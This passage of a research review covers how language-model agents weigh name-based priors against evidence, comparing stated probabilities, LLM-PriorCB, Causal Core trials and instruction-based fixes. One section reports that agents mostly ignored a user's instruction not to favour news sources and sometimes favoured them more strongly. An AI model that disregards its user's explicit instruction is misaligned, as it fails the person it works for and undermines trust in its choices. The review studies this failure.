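Suppose the name "Arid Desert" leads the agent to expect 3 sacks per harvest from a plot that averages 8. If the agent gives the name as much weight as four harvests (n₀ = 4), its estimate is 5.5 after four typical harvests and 7.5 after 36. The prior makes the estimate much too low at first, but its effect shrinks as harvests accumulate. If the agent gives the name as much weight as 100 harvests, its estimate after 36 real ones is still only 4.3.

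All of this assumes that the agent plants the crop. If it expects 3 sacks from Desert and gets 5 from Grassland, it may never try Desert, so even a weak prior goes uncorrected. This seems to have happened to OLMo in the bandit with misleading names. A remedy therefore has to address both the evidence the agent collects and the weight it gives to names.

### Stating the prior as a probability

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave agents explicit probabilities. In its simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. With two boxes, a single check always reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ. Committing immediately is worth p, the probability that the more likely box has the prize, so the agent should commit if p is greater than γ.

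Ding and colleagues describe a strategy that uses the same threshold for three boxes, though it isn't always best there. With probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% and γ = 0.72, committing immediately is worth 0.70, while checking first is worth about 0.66. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed their reference strategy on 100 three-box problems.

| | Probabilities not given | Probabilities given |
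|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 11% | 20% |
| Reasons first | 23% | 94% |

The probabilities raised the average reward from 0.476 to 0.625 when the model could reason, close to the reference strategy's 0.649, but didn't raise it when the model couldn't. So even a small model can weigh a prior against the penalty for checking if it has both as numbers and can reason about them. But an agent without the probabilities couldn't have followed the reference strategy however well it reasoned, so part of the gain comes from giving the agent information it lacked.

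The gains on more realistic tasks were much smaller. In one task, the agent could answer a factual question from memory or take a penalty to retrieve a document first. The relevant prior was its chance of being right from memory. Its stated confidence was a very poor estimate of that chance, with an average calibration error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues used separate questions to estimate how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence, and correcting for this cut the error to 3 points. Adding the corrected probabilities to the prompt raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

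In the other task, the agent had to read a data file whose name gave clues about its format, and it could test its guesses before running the full code. A small predictor, trained on other file names, supplied a probability for each format. Adding these probabilities raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 for an agent not trained on the task, and from 0.259 to 0.268 for one that was. The agent trained without the probabilities always ran a test first, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high, while agents given the probabilities varied their testing with the penalty. The probabilities therefore changed how agents explored as well as the evidence behind their final answers.

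None of these comparisons used deliberately misleading names. The predictor learned from files that followed the same naming conventions as the test files, so its probabilities suited the environment. An agent that follows stated probabilities closely would probably follow false ones too.

### Letting an algorithm weigh the prior

In *LLM-PriorCB*, a language model estimates in advance how well each option would suit each situation, using only their descriptions. These estimates become the starting values of a LinUCB algorithm with separate weights for each option. The algorithm then makes every choice and updates the chosen option's weights without calling the model again.

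On the farm, the model could supply the starting estimate m₀ and the designer could choose its weight n₀. A low estimate for Desert would make the algorithm plant Grassland first, but the uncertainty bonus would eventually make it try Desert. The prior would affect both exploration and choice, and the designer would control how quickly its influence fades.

*LLM-PriorCB* includes a proof that its algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero even with a wrong prior, although the prior's accuracy affects how much uncertainty the algorithm has to allow for. On film ratings and on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the algorithm had less total regret than LinUCB without such a prior, another method called CBLI, and language models that chose for themselves. These experiments didn't compare helpful descriptions with misleading ones, so only the proof supports the claim about wrong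 priors. The guarantee may matter little in a short task, because an agent with ten turns may use them all before the prior fades.

### Accepting only what controlled trials support

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, take a stricter approach with a program called Causal Core. It keeps a memory of what each action does, including which variable the action changes, under what conditions, to what value and after what delay. A claim enters the memory only after trials of the action and of a reference action in the same context. If p₁ is the share of trials in which the predicted effect follows the action, and p₀ the share in which it follows the reference action, the claim must satisfy

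p₁ − p₀ ≥ λ

where λ is a chosen threshold. On the farm, the claim that watering the desert plot produces good years might require good years to be 30 points more common with watering than without it. Other checks guard against a wrong delay and against measurements that merely track the real effect, as a gauge tracks the moisture in soil.

This test uses only results, so a language model could propose the claims without its expectations counting as evidence for them. The idea is similar to locking a judge's notes before the verdict, except that it uses trials instead of quotations.

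The program accepted only 5.6% of claims that named a tracking measurement instead of the real target. Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to answer questions about the effects of actions from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The probe was 96% accurate in the original environment but 58% accurate after the delays changed, while the program's memory scored 100%. The program had controlled trials designed to identify such facts, so the gap mainly shows how useful those trials are and doesn't measure how well Qwen weighs a prior against evidence.

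Controlled trials can be expensive. After a change in the environment, the program retests only the claims whose predictions have begun to fail. Suppose a prediction is at least Δ more likely to fail if its claim has changed. With N claims in memory, the program can identify exactly the changed ones with probability at least 1 − δ if it makes

m ≥ (2/Δ²) ln(N/δ)

checks of each claim. For ten claims, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that means 43 checks per claim. An agent that can afford only ten would often do better to act on a reasonably good prior.

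This remedy changes exploration by requiring the agent to run paired trials, and it changes the final decision through what the memory contains. The tests included misleading measurements, which track the real effect but are bad evidence. These differ from misleading names, which create an expectation before the agent has any evidence.

### Telling the agent to ignore a preference

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested one on 12 models from six providers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. For each of 3,855 news events, an agent received three articles, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had to choose one and explain why. The order of the articles varied so that no outlet benefited from its position.

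Each model did this under six conditions. In three of them, the prompt hid the outlets' names, showed them, or showed them with an instruction not to favour any source. The other three swapped the names between articles, for example by putting left-leaning outlets' names on right-leaning outlets' articles and vice versa.

Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Exchanging the names also shifted the choices, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under other outlets' names. The instruction did little to reduce these preferences and sometimes strengthened them, but Khan and colleagues tested it only with the correct names. The agents received all three articles at once, so the test covers the final decision but not exploration.

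A preference for a source, like one for a plot's name, can be reasonable. In another test, the models made fairly sensible use of journals' names when comparing equivalent research papers. A paper credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. In the news test, however, the user had asked the agent not to favour any source, and it mostly failed to comply.

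Instructions worked better when they told the agent what to look for. When choosing between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. Telling it to focus on speed raised how often it picked the fastest delivery from 53.9% to 69.3%. In the bandit with misleading names, telling agents to explore usually helped more than only warning them about the names. One reason may be that an agent can check which price is lowest, but can't easily tell which article it would have chosen without seeing the outlets.

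The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and many are small. The larger ones generally had stronger source preferences, so there is little reason to assume that scale alone fixes the problem. Newer models may follow the instruction better, though.

### Which remedy for which failure?

| Remedy | Changes exploration? | Changes the final decision? | Tested with misleading labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
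| State probabilities (Ding and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give the prior to a bandit algorithm (*LLM-PriorCB*) | Yes | Yes, since the algorithm makes every choice | A proof covers wrong priors |
| Require controlled trials (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, through the memory | Only with misleading measurements |
| Tell the agent to ignore sources (Khan and colleagues) | Not tested | Very little | No, exchanged names appeared only without the instruction |

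The effects aren't comparable across the rows because the tasks and baselines differ, but how each method works gives some guidance on when to use it. If the labels are reliable and trials are scarce, stating the probabilities makes sense because the agent can use the prior immediately. If the labels may be wrong and the agent can run many trials, a bandit algorithm is safer because it keeps some chance of trying the option with the unattractive name. Controlled trials suit cases where acting on a false claim would be worse than acting late.
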